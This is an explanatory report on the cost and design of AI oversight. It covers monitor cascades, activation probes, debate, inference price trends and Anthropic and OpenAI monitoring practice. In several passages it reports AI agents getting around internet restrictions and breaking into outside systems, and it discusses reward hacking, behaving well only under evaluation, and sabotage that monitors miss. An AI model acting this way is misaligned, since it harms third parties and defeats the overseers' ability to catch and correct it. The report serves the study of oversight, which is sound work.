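# Oversight methods that become practical only when inference is very cheap

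## What does it cost to have one AI check another?

AI oversight means finding out what an AI system is doing and stepping in when it does something its operators did not want. Much of this work now consists of reading records of what AI agents did. Agents are models that work through long tasks on their own, browsing the web, writing and running code, and sometimes directing other agents. Each run leaves a long written record, and people cannot keep up with them all, so companies have other AI models read them. Each record read this way adds to the cost of oversight, and some methods use so much computation that they are practical only when computation is very cheap.

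Inference is running a trained model to produce output. Providers measure and price it in tokens, units of text that average about three quarters of an English word. A transcript is the full record of one run, including the instructions, any visible reasoning, the actions and the output. The AI doing the task is the worker, and the AI checking it is the monitor. According to *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a summary from the AI governance research centre GovAI, monitors inside the leading AI companies usually read transcripts after the worker has acted and flag the suspicious ones. People then review the flagged transcripts and decide whether they are really concerning and how to respond.

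### More text than people can read

In August 2026, about 30,000 agents at a time were doing research and engineering work at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, used the company's published figures to estimate how many transcripts these agents produce. Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, or one or two in every thousand, so the total must be between 50 and 100 million a week. People read about 50 of them, at most one in a million. These transcript figures cover only the company's most-used internal platform. At OpenAI, the share of internal coding transcripts that reached a person was higher, between one in 100,000 and one in 10,000.

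The transcripts are also long. Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026), in *Transect*, describe transcripts of hundreds of pages and one evaluation that produced almost 13 million tokens. When OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics, they generated 130 billion tokens in 88 hours. Pistillo and colleagues estimate that one person reading full-time would need 3,500 to 4,500 years to read them all.

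When a person and a model can do the same checking job, the model is far cheaper. *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (2026) gives an example from scoring recorded conversations with voice assistants. A trained rater needs six to eight minutes to score a five-minute conversation, so having three raters score each of 100 conversations a week takes about 35 hours. Two models do the scoring for a few dollars. This comparison is a rough internal estimate, and under the paper's plan people still handle the two most contentious scores and spot-check 10% of the rest.

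### The formula, and a reference workload

The cost of having models read transcripts is a product of five numbers:

cost of checking = transcripts × share read × tokens each × number of passes × price per token

The share read is also known as coverage. A pass is one complete reading by one monitor.

If a company's agents produce one million transcripts a day, each 100,000 tokens long, and a monitor costs $1 per million tokens read, then reading every transcript once costs $100,000 a day, or ten cents a transcript. Reading them all five times costs $500,000 a day, more than $180 million a year. Reading a random 1% once costs only $1,000 a day, but about 99% of any problems will be in transcripts the monitor never reads. Each transcript is about 75,000 words, the length of a novel. A person reading 240 words a minute would need a little over five hours to finish one, so the company would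 need about 650,000 full-time readers to cover them all.

A workload of this size is realistic. By the estimate above, Anthropic's platform produces seven to fourteen times as many transcripts a day, though its transcripts may well be shorter.

A quick read costs ten cents a transcript, but a serious investigation costs far more. In 2026 OpenAI agents got around restrictions on internet access during internal testing and broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports that METR's team spent roughly $400,000 on model use to analyse about 1,300 transcripts, along with 1.2 million file fragments from a message board the agents had set up. If all the money had gone on the transcripts, the cost would be about $300 each, three thousand times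 the ten cents in the reference workload. The cost was higher because many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens and investigators presumably went through the same transcripts many times with different questions.

The formula also leaves out the cost of the tokens the monitor writes, of storing logs and of having people deal with flags. A monitor that reasons before giving its verdict writes more than the verdict, and providers usually charge more for tokens written than for tokens read. In *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) give the example of a bank that uses agents to take on new clients. Keeping and processing a record of every model call, reasoning step and tool use would be impractical by itself, and other firms hold much of the data anyway.

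Whether $100,000 a day is a lot depends on what the company spends on the work itself. The overhead ratio is spending on checking divided by spending on the work checked. If the agents in the reference workload cost $1 million a day to run, one reading has an overhead ratio of 10% and five readings 50%. A fall in the price of all tokens doesn't change this ratio, since the work gets cheaper along with the checking. The ratio drops only if the company checks more efficiently or if monitors get cheaper faster than the agents they check. As an example of more efficient checking, Srikumar and Nguyen cite Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, filters that screen a model's conversations for forbidden content. These once added 23% to the computation used and now add about 1%. Anthropic achieved this by running a light check on everything and reserving more intensive analysis for the small share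 the light check flagged. In terms of the formula, the company cut the share that the expensive monitor reads without changing the price per token.

### How cost grows with thoroughness

More checking always costs more, but how much more depends heavily on the method.

Cost rises in proportion to the number of times a model reads the text, so ten readings cost ten times as much as one. Sampling ten answers from a model also costs ten times as much as sampling one.

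The cost of a debate, in which two AIs argue opposite sides of a question before a judge, grows roughly with the square of the debate's length, because each speaker has to reread everything said so far. If each turn is 1,000 tokens long, the speakers in a 10-turn debate read nothing before the first turn, 1,000 tokens before the second, and so on up to 9,000 before the tenth, for a total of 45,000. Over 100 turns they read 4.95 million, which is 110 times as many. At $1 per million tokens, this reading costs under five cents for the shorter debate and almost five dollars for the longer one. A company that held a 100-turn debate about each of its million daily transcripts would pay nearly $5 million a day. Providers often charge less for text a model has already processed, which lowers the bill, but the cost still grows roughly with the square of the length.

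If a method repeatedly breaks a question into sub-questions and answers every one, the number of questions grows exponentially with depth. With three sub-questions at each step, a tree five levels deep contains 364 questions, ten levels 88,573, and fifteen levels more than 21 million. At 1,000 tokens a question and $1 per million tokens, answering one original question would cost 36 cents at five levels, $89 at ten and about $21,500 at fifteen.

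The table shows how much extra thoroughness the same budget buys if the price of a token falls by a factor of 100.

| Method | Cost | What a hundredfold price cut buys |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated reading, *k* passes | proportional to *k* | 100 times as many passes |
| Debate with full rereading, *r* turns | roughly proportional to *r*² | 10 times as many turns |
| Full tree of sub-questions, three per step, *d* levels | roughly proportional to 3^*d* | about 4 more levels |

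So even a very large price cut barely changes how deep a full tree can go. Getting the benefit of a deep tree requires a way to skip most of its branches.

### What holds a method back

One way to find out whether price is the obstacle is to set the price per token to zero and ask what would change.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) points out that reading all traffic with the most capable monitors is very expensive. Cheap monitors therefore read broadly, and strong ones look only at riskier activity. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of 481 million transcripts in which Claude read only the 9.2 million that a simpler scan had picked out. If inference were free, there would be little reason to limit what the stronger model reads.

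Even free tokens would not reduce the time people spend reviewing flags unless the company also let models settle them. If the monitors in the reference workload flagged transcripts at the rate Anthropic reports, people would face 1,000 to 2,000 flags a day. At 15 minutes each, that is 250 to 500 hours of work daily. Pistillo and colleagues consider an incident that sets off 5,000 flags at once. At 50 reviews a week, the backlog would take almost two years to clear, although they allow that staff could speed up in an emergency. Cybersecurity teams already have a similar problem. Srikumar and Nguyen cite a figure of 71% for burnout among analysts in security operations centres, many of whose alerts are false. Anthropic has also called human reading of unflagged traffic impractical at the scale of modern deployments and a possible privacy problem.

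Even people with only a few agents tend not to watch them work. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that software developers rarely followed their agents in real time and relied on reviewing the finished output. The study attributes this to the developers delegating small tasks that finished quickly, so the finding may not hold for longer tasks.

Making a monitor cheaper to run does not make it better at recognising problems. METR's investigators had a larger budget than most auditors, and they still doubted whether their AI readers' reports were truthful. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, treats using one frontier AI to monitor another as typical. But its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in AISI's own testing, several of the properties that make this work are weakening.

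Outsiders can't easily tell how well existing checks work. Anthropic and OpenAI both test their monitors with synthetic attacks, which are transcripts made to contain harmful actions the monitor should catch. According to GovAI, Anthropic publishes how often monitors flag these transcripts, but not how often the flagged transcripts pass the later filters and reach a person. OpenAI reports that its monitor flagged everything its employees had independently reported, but this is weak evidence if employees notice only the obvious cases.

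*A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* projects that having models score the voice-assistant conversations would make 1,000 conversations a week feasible without more raters, and that the engineers' attention would become the new limit.

### Buying safety with computation

In 2019 the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued in "The Bitter Lesson" that general methods which use ever more computation had repeatedly beaten methods built on human insight. The AI safety researcher Jesse Hoogland drew a corollary, "The Sweet Lesson", that solutions to AI safety should scale with computation too. One of Hoogland's examples is debate, which is meant to give more confidence in the answer as the debate gets longer and deeper. Another is a proposed guardrail whose estimates of the risk of catastrophe are supposed to become more accurate the longer it computes.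 Hoogland adds that the method has to be safe in the limit of unlimited computation, and that theorists have to work out whether it is.

Stephen McAleer, who works on AI alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend), made the stronger claim that such methods are necessary. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, presented McAleer's case in the 2025 talk *High-Compute Alignment & Control*. Developers used to train a model mostly on text and then adjust its behaviour with a modest amount of further training. They now add a great deal of reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and receives rewards for success, and this makes it more capable and more goal-directed. McAleer argues that a little alignment training at the end will not fix such a model, because it may learn to recognise the alignment exercises and behave well only there. He also argues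 that small, trusted monitors will not contain it, because it will eventually outwit them. He concludes that the effort put into alignment has to grow along with the effort put into capability.

McAleer's main proposal is to train a grader against a model that searches for behaviour that will fool it. The grader learns from each behaviour that succeeds, and the developer then uses the improved grader both in training and to monitor agents as they work.

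Brown disagreed with McAleer on two points while presenting the case. Brown thought more reinforcement learning amplifies familiar problems such as reward hacking (satisfying the measure of success without doing what was wanted) rather than creating a fundamentally different one. Brown also thought weaker monitors might be able to watch stronger workers, because monitoring is the easier task. This second point greatly affects the cost of monitoring, because if Brown is right, the cost formula can use the price per token of a small, cheap model. On McAleer's view, the monitor has to improve as the worker does, so the company would pay close to frontier prices for every transcript it checks.

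The opposing view is that more computation only amplifies a flawed check. Some of a monitor's misses are accidents, and another reading will catch them. Others happen because the monitor cannot distinguish bad work from good, such as sabotage that resembles routine code cleanup. Five readings then cost five times as much and return the same wrong verdict. The problem is worse if the verdict is also used to train the worker, because training then rewards whatever the monitor misses. Researchers have seen this when training a language model against a learned scoring model. The score keeps rising, but the quality it is meant to measure eventually declines. The gap is smaller with a larger scoring model. So it seems to matter a lot whether the extra computation goes into improving the check or into training the worker against it.

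McAleer's contest puts the compute into the check, but Brown pointed out that somebody has to know when the grader has been fooled. The grader can become very robust on tasks where the right answer is known, but its developers can only hope that this robustness carries over to tasks where the answer is unknown.

Apollo Research's *A scalable monitoring research agenda* (2026) runs into the same difficulty. Its aim is to learn how to spend $10–100 million on extremely good monitors for coding agents, the cost of 100 to 1,000 days of single readings in the reference workload. Where no program can check whether a transcript contains a failure, other monitors have to label the training data, so building a good monitor requires already having one. Apollo tries to get around this by giving the labelling monitor information the final one will lack, such as the attack strategy in use, and by letting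 it use far more time and computation. In early results, combining the scores of several monitors brought clear improvements, as did further training. Debates between monitors and step-by-step investigation of transcripts have not beaten the simple combinations.

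## How fast is inference getting cheaper, and does oversight get cheaper with it?

At $1 per million tokens, reading every transcript in the reference workload once costs $100,000 a day. Published estimates of how fast such prices fall range from 7% to more than 90% a year. Much of the disagreement comes from people measuring different prices, so a company forecasting next year's monitoring costs has to pick the right price to track.

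### The price of a given result

Roodman and Bye (2026) report one of the fastest falls in cost in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, written for the research group Epoch AI. For dates spanning about three years, they worked out the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks (standard tests of AI ability) in mathematics, science and games such as chess. That cost fell by 47% a quarter, or about 13-fold a year. The yearly fall was 16- to 19-fold in mathematics and 7- to 10-fold in the games.

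One example is GPQA Diamond, a PhD-level multiple-choice exam in physics, chemistry and biology. In January 2025, a model in OpenAI's o3 series scored 75% at an average cost of $0.30 a question. Just under 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004 a question, roughly 725 times less.

The price of a given level of performance falls fastest just after a model first reaches that level. The initial rate is equivalent to 75-fold a year, and two years later it has slowed to 4.7-fold a year. Roodman and Bye suggest that the first company to reach a level can charge a premium until competitors catch up. The slower rate may matter more for oversight, because when a company uses an older model as its monitor, the price of that level of performance is already falling more slowly.

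Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, estimated that the cost of achieving a given benchmark score fell 5- to 10-fold a year between April 2024 and November 2025. They calculated the cost by multiplying the number of tokens each model used on the benchmark by the lowest price any provider charged at the time. The estimate covers only models on the price-performance frontier, meaning that no earlier model was both cheaper and better. Across all models, the fall was slower by almost a factor of two.

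Gundlach and colleagues also tried to separate the causes of the price decline. They restricted the analysis to open-weight models because anyone can run these, which keeps providers from charging much more than their serving costs. After adjusting for falling hardware prices, they found a remaining decline of about threefold a year, which they attribute to better algorithms. The rest of the decline came from cheaper chips and thinner profit margins, and margins can't keep shrinking indefinitely.

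All these figures describe a level of performance that some model has already reached. The cost of running the best available models on the same benchmarks instead rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because newer models were bigger and reasoned at greater length.

### The price of a token

In *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, Du (2026) analyzed 62 milestone prices that providers posted per million input tokens from 2020 to 2026. Prices halved about every 1.1 years among models costing under 50 cents, and every 1.55 years in the middle tier. Prices for flagship models, which cost more than $5, did not fall steadily, and a smooth downward curve accounts for only about 3% of their variation.

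Du attributes this to the premium on reasoning models, which averaged 31.5 times the price of other models but varied widely from quarter to quarter. For example, OpenAI charged $15 for its o1 model, and the Chinese company DeepSeek then released a reasoning model at 55 cents. Du sorts models into tiers partly by price, so a flagship model that gets much cheaper drops out of the flagship tier. This would make flagship prices look steadier than they are.

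Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, measured the same market in two ways, using more than 21,000 posted prices. Zhu first followed each model's own price from month to month and found that prices fell 7% a year between January 2025 and July 2026. Zhu then estimated each model's capability from benchmark scores and found that the price of a given level of capability fell about 40% a year. The two rates differ because companies rarely cut the price of an existing model by much. Instead, they release a better one at a similar price, and the average price of the models on sale rose slightly.

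The 40% figure is uncertain, with a statistical interval from 10% to 59%. When Zhu dropped six benchmarks that may have been in some models' training data, the estimate fell to around 30%. Half of the total fall in quality-adjusted price happened in two months of 2025, when strong, cheap models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the data. The price did not fall from January to July 2026.

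Zhu could not establish whether the price of a completed task had fallen. The token counts came from a single measurement in the summer of 2026, and the data covered only 14 of the 87 models in Epoch's record of the cheapest ways to reach each score. So Zhu's slower figure doesn't refute the 13-fold one.

Per-token estimates of the price decline have also been much higher. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI found that the per-token price of models reaching a given benchmark score fell 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the score. Epoch has since said that this evidence is not ideal, because it ignores how many tokens reasoning models use and is probably skewed by models having trained on the test questions.

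### The price customers paid

Silicon Data and Ramp publish indexes of what customers actually pay, which, unlike list prices, reflect discounts and which models customers chose. Phillips (2026), in *The AI boom has a new complication*, reported that Silicon Data's index fell 54%, from $2.07 per million tokens in late May 2026 to just under $1 in October. Ramp, which manages spending for businesses, tracks what its customers pay OpenAI and Anthropic. Its index fell 48% from a peak of $1.22 in late February.

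Some of this drop came from price cuts. *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, the model in the exam example, by 80%. But customers were also switching to cheaper models, and frontier models' share of usage on Ramp's platform fell from 53% in early August to 45% by September. Long agent sessions also lowered the average, because providers charge less for text they have already processed.

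Neither switching to small models nor reusing processed text makes a given monitor cheaper. A company that already monitors with a small model can't save by switching to one, and a monitor that reads each transcript once has little processed text to reuse. The cost of checking therefore probably fell less than the average price paid.

It's also unclear how long the price cuts can continue. In *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, Phillips (2026) reported that token prices fell in 2026 while the cost of renting GPUs, the chips that run the models, rose. While rents are rising, providers can cut token prices further only by improving their software or accepting lower margins.

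### Which of these prices a monitor pays

| Estimate | Price | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Roodman and Bye | Cheapest way to reach a benchmark score | Down 13-fold a year |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Running a benchmark at a given score | Down 5- to 10-fold a year |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Running the benchmark on the best models | Up 3- to 18-fold a year |
| Du | List price per token, cheapest tier | Down 1.9-fold a year |
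| Du | List price per token, flagship tier | No steady trend |
| Zhu | List price per token at a given capability | Down 1.7-fold a year |
| Zhu | List price per token of the same model | Down 1.07-fold a year |
| Ramp, via Phillips | Average price businesses paid per token | Down 1.9-fold in about eight months |

For oversight, the difference between price per token and price per result matters most. A model can answer exam questions more cheaply by using fewer reasoning tokens, but a monitor reviewing a 100,000-token transcript has to read all of it, however capable the monitor is.

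Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) gives an example from FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to get roughly 27% of the problems right. By December, GPT-5.2 needed only about 5 million. The total cost fell only about threefold, so the price per output token must have nearly tripled. A monitor that spends most of its budget on reading input would have gained little from the shorter reasoning, and if input prices rose in the same way, its bill would have gone up.

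So 13-fold a year is probably too optimistic for plain reading. Zhu also measured the lowest price per token among models above a fixed level of capability, which is the closest match to a monitor's position. That price fell 37% a year for models above the midpoint of the January 2025 market and 57% a year for models in the top quarter. Few models met either threshold at the start, so these figures are rough.

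A monitor that reasons at length before its verdict benefits more from efficient thinking, but its cost is also harder to predict. *The Price Reversal Phenomenon* (Zou, 2026) compared eight reasoning models across twelve tasks. In 32% of pairwise comparisons, the model with the lower list price cost more in total, so a company choosing a monitor by list price could easily pick the more expensive one. Gemini 3 Flash had a list price 80% below that of GPT-5.4, but running it on all the tasks cost 38% more. The same model could also use almost ten times as many thinking tokens on one run of a question as on another.

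### Why the overhead ratio can stay the same

Whatever the right rate is, it usually applies to the agents as well as their monitors. If the worker's cost is expressed per token of transcript, the overhead ratio comes down to

overhead ratio = share read × number of passes × (monitor's price per token ÷ worker's cost per token)

The ratio of the cost of monitoring to the cost of running the agents does not depend on the number or length of the transcripts. The agents in the reference workload cost $1 million a day, or $10 per million tokens of transcript. The monitor's price is a tenth of that, so reading every transcript once costs 10% as much as running the agents, and the ratio stays at 10% if both prices fall together.

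The company's total bill falls if it runs the same number of agents, but companies tend to use more agents when they are cheaper. If the company keeps spending $1 million a day on agents, it will have 13 times as many transcripts a year later, and reading them all once will still cost $100,000 a day.

Monitoring can also become more expensive relative to the work it checks. Suppose the company moves its routine work to agents that cost a tenth as much, but still needs the same monitor to check them. The work now costs $1 per million tokens, the same as the monitor, so having the monitor read everything once doubles the bill. The drift towards cheaper models in Ramp's data could have this effect wherever companies switch to cheaper agents before cheaper monitors.

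### Running the reference workload forward

The table shows the daily cost of one full reading, first with the workload constant at one million transcripts a day and then with it growing tenfold a year. It includes Zhu's 40% because that figure is closer to the cost of reading for a monitor.

| Annual fall in price | Same workload, after 1 year | After 2 years | Tenfold growth, after 1 year | After 2 years |
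|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13-fold | $7,700 | $590 | $77,000 | $59,000 |
| 5-fold | $20,000 | $4,000 | $200,000 | $400,000 |
| 40% | $60,000 | $36,000 | $600,000 | $3.6 million |

If the workload stays the same, full reading becomes cheap within two years at either of the faster rates of price decline. If the workload grows tenfold a year, the bill falls only if prices drop more than tenfold a year. With prices falling 40% a year, the bill is 36 times higher after two years. The overhead ratio is 10% in every cell, as long as the agents' own tokens get cheaper at the same rate.

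Token use has grown more than tenfold in some parts of the market. *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that paid token use on OpenRouter, a service through which developers use many companies' models, rose 44-fold between early January and mid-November 2026. The average price fell 83%, but spending still rose 7.6-fold. Some of that growth may come from customers moving to OpenRouter from elsewhere. Among the businesses in Ramp's data, token use grew 11.1-fold and spending 4.7-fold, according to Tunguz's *Will AI Deflate Like Lightbulbs or Compound Like Copper?* (2026).

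More recently, spending has grown much more slowly than use. In August and September 2026, Ramp's customers used more tokens while their spending stayed flat, for the first time. Spending rose by only 1.65% in October, according to Kharazian (2026), in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*. If a company's use grew while its spending stayed flat, and it put 10% of its AI budget into checking, its checking budget would have stayed the same. Lower prices would have let that budget cover the extra transcripts, but would have left nothing for closer reading.

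Hardware could support far more agents than the roughly 30,000 working at Anthropic. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that the memory shipped with AI chips through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million frontier-model agents at once, or billions on efficient open models.

### Do capable models stay expensive to run?

The price of the newest models matters if monitors have to keep up with the agents they watch. The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that reinforcement learning improves models largely by teaching them to make good use of longer outputs. Developers can spread the cost of training over all their users, but someone has to pay for each long output. Ord compared the slopes of OpenAI's published charts and estimated that matching the gain from 100 times more inference takes about 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. If that's right, further progress will come mostly from longer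 and more expensive inference runs.

Epoch AI agreed that the newest capabilities are expensive at first but doubted that they stay so. It roughly estimated that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls 5- to 10-fold a year. At the faster rate, a job that costs $50,000 when an AI first manages it would cost $5,000 a year later and $500 the year after. Epoch also thought that Ord's 10,000-fold estimate rested on thin data, because OpenAI had removed the numbers from one axis of the charts, and that training methods had probably improved since then.

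The two positions are mostly compatible, because Ord is describing the latest models and Epoch is describing how the price of the same abilities changes once newer models are out. A company that always runs the latest agents faces the costs Ord describes, and it also has longer transcripts to monitor because those agents produce longer outputs. Whether it must pay frontier prices for the monitor too depends on whether a weaker model can watch a stronger one, which McAleer and Brown disagree about.

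Companies often make cheap models by distillation, training a small model to imitate a larger one. Epoch cautions that heavily distilled models seem more brittle and tend to do disproportionately well on benchmarks. Brittleness would be a serious weakness in a monitor, which has to recognise unusual behaviour and may face an agent trying to hide it. The price of achieving a given benchmark score could therefore fall much faster than the price of monitoring of a given quality.

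### When cheaper inference does help oversight

Oversight gets cheaper most clearly when an older monitor is good enough. Suppose a company upgrades its agents every year and keeps paying $10 per million tokens for their work, while the price of a monitor with unchanged abilities falls fivefold a year. The overhead ratio of one full reading drops from 10% to 2% after one year and 0.4% after two. After one year, the company could instead keep the ratio at 10% and read everything five times. An older monitor works best for catching behavior that doesn't get harder to spot as agents improve, such as deleting a log file or using a forbidden password. It works less well for subtle sabotage, which more capable agents can disguise better.

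Falling prices also help an outside auditor with a fixed budget, because the auditor isn't paying for the agents. If prices fell 13-fold, the model use in METR's $400,000 investigation would cost about $31,000. An auditor with $1,000 a day could read 1% of the reference workload now, 13% after a year and all of it after two.

That gain depends on the workload staying the same size. If the number of transcripts also grows tenfold a year, the auditor's coverage rises only from 1% to 1.7% after two years. If prices fall fivefold a year instead, coverage shrinks to 0.25%. In both cases the auditor reads far more transcripts, which helps it find common problems. But when coverage shrinks, the auditor is more likely to miss a single bad transcript.

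Cheaper inference also helps when the work is worth much more than it costs. Each transcript in the reference workload costs $1 to produce and ten cents to read. If all token prices fall 13-fold, the agent's work costs about eight cents, and the company could still spend ten cents on checking, which would buy 13 readings. The overhead ratio would rise from 10% to 130%, but if the finished task is worth $5 to the company, it would get that value for 18 cents, including checks, instead of $1.10.

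A company that caps checking at a fixed share of its AI budget would miss this opportunity. But companies can afford less extra checking per run as they give agents less valuable jobs. Once an agent's run costs eight cents, it makes sense to use one for a task worth 20 cents, and ten cents of checking would then take most of the 12-cent profit. The harm an agent can do doesn't shrink with the value of its task, since an agent tidying up old files for a few cents may have access to the same servers as one doing valuable engineering work.

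## Can an AI read everything that other AIs do?

A company can run some check on every transcript for much less than the cost of a full reading by using a cascade, in which a cheap monitor reads everything and more expensive monitors read only what it flags. Cascades have already made full coverage affordable for some kinds of problem. But when bad transcripts are rare, even an accurate monitor raises far more false alarms than real ones, and cheaper tokens do little to help the people who have to sort through the alarms.

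### What a cascade costs

For a cascade with two stages,

cost per transcript = first-stage cost + share flagged × second-stage cost

Suppose a weaker first-stage monitor reads every transcript for one cent each and flags 2% of them for a stronger second-stage monitor, which does the ten-cent reading from the reference workload. The average cost is then 1.2 cents per transcript, so the daily bill is $12,000 instead of $100,000. The first stage accounts for $10,000 of that. Halving its price would save $5,000 a day, while halving the price of the second stage would save only $1,000.

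*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes a real cascade with the same pattern, which Anthropic built to screen conversations with Claude for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The first-stage model cost about a third as much as the second for the same traffic and passed on around 10% of what it read, so it accounted for about 77% of the total cost.

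A cascade can miss bad transcripts at every stage. If two stages each catch 90% of them, and their errors are unrelated, the cascade catches only 81%. Designers therefore set the first stage to flag generously. Cunningham and colleagues could do this because a false alarm at the first stage only leads to a second reading, whereas one at the last stage means refusing a legitimate customer.

### Anthropic's scan of 481 million transcripts

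In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models gained access to other organisations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The test prompts said there was no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it available. Anthropic found the incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet.

To save time, Anthropic had relied on an AI agent's search, which missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. The company found these transcripts in August while gathering material for METR, and they included a fourth incident. A better monitor would have missed that incident too if it had read only the original 141,000 transcripts.

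Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs, tests unrelated to cybersecurity, and the logs of agents working under other agents. The first stage checked for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses and web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9%. Claude reviewed those and found the four known incidents again, but no others of similar or greater severity.

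At ten cents a transcript, having Claude read all 481 million would have cost $48.1 million, and reading the 9.2 million would have cost $920,000. Searching for web addresses hardly requires a language model, so the first stage probably added little to the cost. If it had cost even one cent a transcript, it would have added $4.8 million, most of the total.

The scan found all four known incidents, which is encouraging but fairly weak evidence that it misses little. A scan that caught only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time, and Anthropic already knew what it was looking for when it designed this one. The result is also little evidence of how well the scan catches problems that don't involve the internet, because the first stage wasn't set up to flag them.

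### OpenAI's layers

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (late October 2026) lists four automated layers for monitoring agents inside the company: activation probes, which read a model's internal numbers while it runs; a model that reviews the agent's work; an investigative agent; and an automated investigation. People then respond to what remains.

If each of four automated layers passed on a tenth of the transcripts it received, one in 10,000 would reach a person. That is the upper end of the range for OpenAI's internal coding transcripts. In the reference workload, it would mean 100 transcripts a day, or 25 hours of human review at 15 minutes each. But if each layer also caught 90% of the bad transcripts it received, 66% of the bad transcripts would reach a person.

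According to *Exstill* (2026), a paper about a processor for language models, OpenAI also monitors customers' use of its Astra model, checking all inference that involves tools for misalignment. Tools let a model run code or change files, so this covers much of the activity that could do direct damage. OpenAI has said the monitoring takes significant computation.

### How activation probes cut the price

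As a language model processes a token, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. An activation probe is a small classifier that takes these numbers as its input. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

probability of harm = σ(*w* · *x* + *b*)

Here *x* is the list of activations, *w* is the list of weights, *b* is a constant, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Developers set the weights by training the probe on labelled examples of harmful and harmless text.

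Probes need little extra computation because the worker has already computed the activations. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues, a probe on an open model with 27 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate model with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations to read the same token, roughly 21,000 times as many. By that ratio, if the small model's reading cost $100,000 a day, the probe's arithmetic would cost about $5, not counting the cost of building the probe and handling the data.

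Only whoever runs the worker can get this saving, because it depends on having the worker's activations. An outside auditor who receives transcripts doesn't have them, and neither does a company that rents its agents from a provider. An auditor with a copy of the model could recompute the activations by running it over the transcripts, but that would take as much compute as a full reading.

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks sent to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. A probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a language model doing the same job. In the best cascade, the probe handled cases alone when its score was very low or very high and passed the uncertain ones, about 8%, to Flash. This made fewer errors than using Flash alone, at about one-fiftieth of the cost,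 though the error bars were wide. The cost fell to about 2%, rather than 8%, presumably because the cascade rarely sent Flash the longest inputs.

Long inputs were the hardest for probes to classify, which matters for agents whose transcripts run to 100,000 tokens. Averaging a probe's scores over a whole text dilutes the signal from a short harmful passage, and the simplest averaging probe missed 99% of the harmful requests in long inputs. Taking the highest score instead makes false alarms more likely as the text gets longer, and one such probe flagged 82% of harmless long inputs. The design Kramár and colleagues chose for further experiments averages scores over ten tokens at a time and takes the highest average. It missed 3% of the harmful long inputs and flagged 1.2% of the harmless ones. The work contributed to probes that Google now runs in Gemini products.

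*AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of January 2026*, a research digest, points out that the Anthropic and Google systems are both designed to detect misuse by people. Neither is designed to detect misbehaviour by the model itself, which is often the main concern in monitoring agents.

Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes probes for that second purpose. Goodfire compared average activations across simple synthetic code examples and found a pattern that accompanied reward hacking. The text that activated this pattern most strongly was about cheating and gaming a metric. Goodfire reports that its probes caught cases that language models reading the worker's reasoning had missed, and generalized well beyond their training data.

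Goodfire sells tools for inspecting models, so it has a commercial interest in these results. It also says that using a second language model as the judge is slow and prohibitively expensive. That may be true if the judge reads everything, but is less convincing for a cascade in which the judge reads a few percent.

### Cheaper methods or cheaper tokens?

Anthropic's classifiers give the clearest evidence on what has made full coverage practical. In the first version, one classifier screened what the user wrote and another screened Claude's reply. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) estimated the overhead at about 23% by sampling 1,000 exchanges from Claude.ai and counting the tokens each classifier would read and write. The classifiers wrote at most one token each, so almost all the overhead came from reading. Anthropic later cut the overhead to about 1%.

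Cunningham and colleagues compared four designs and paid people to try to get past each one. For each design, the table shows the computation it used relative to a version of the original design and the number of serious failures the testers found.

| Design | Relative computation | Serious failures per million attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
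| One classifier reading the whole exchange | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The last design used about 1/43 as much computation as the single classifier and seems to have been at least as hard to get past. But the failure rates are based on very few cases, with 13 failures for the first design and one for the last. Updating the classifier and running it more efficiently cut the computation threefold. The cascade and the probe cut it by a further factor of about 14, so in this case better methods saved more computation than more efficient models did.

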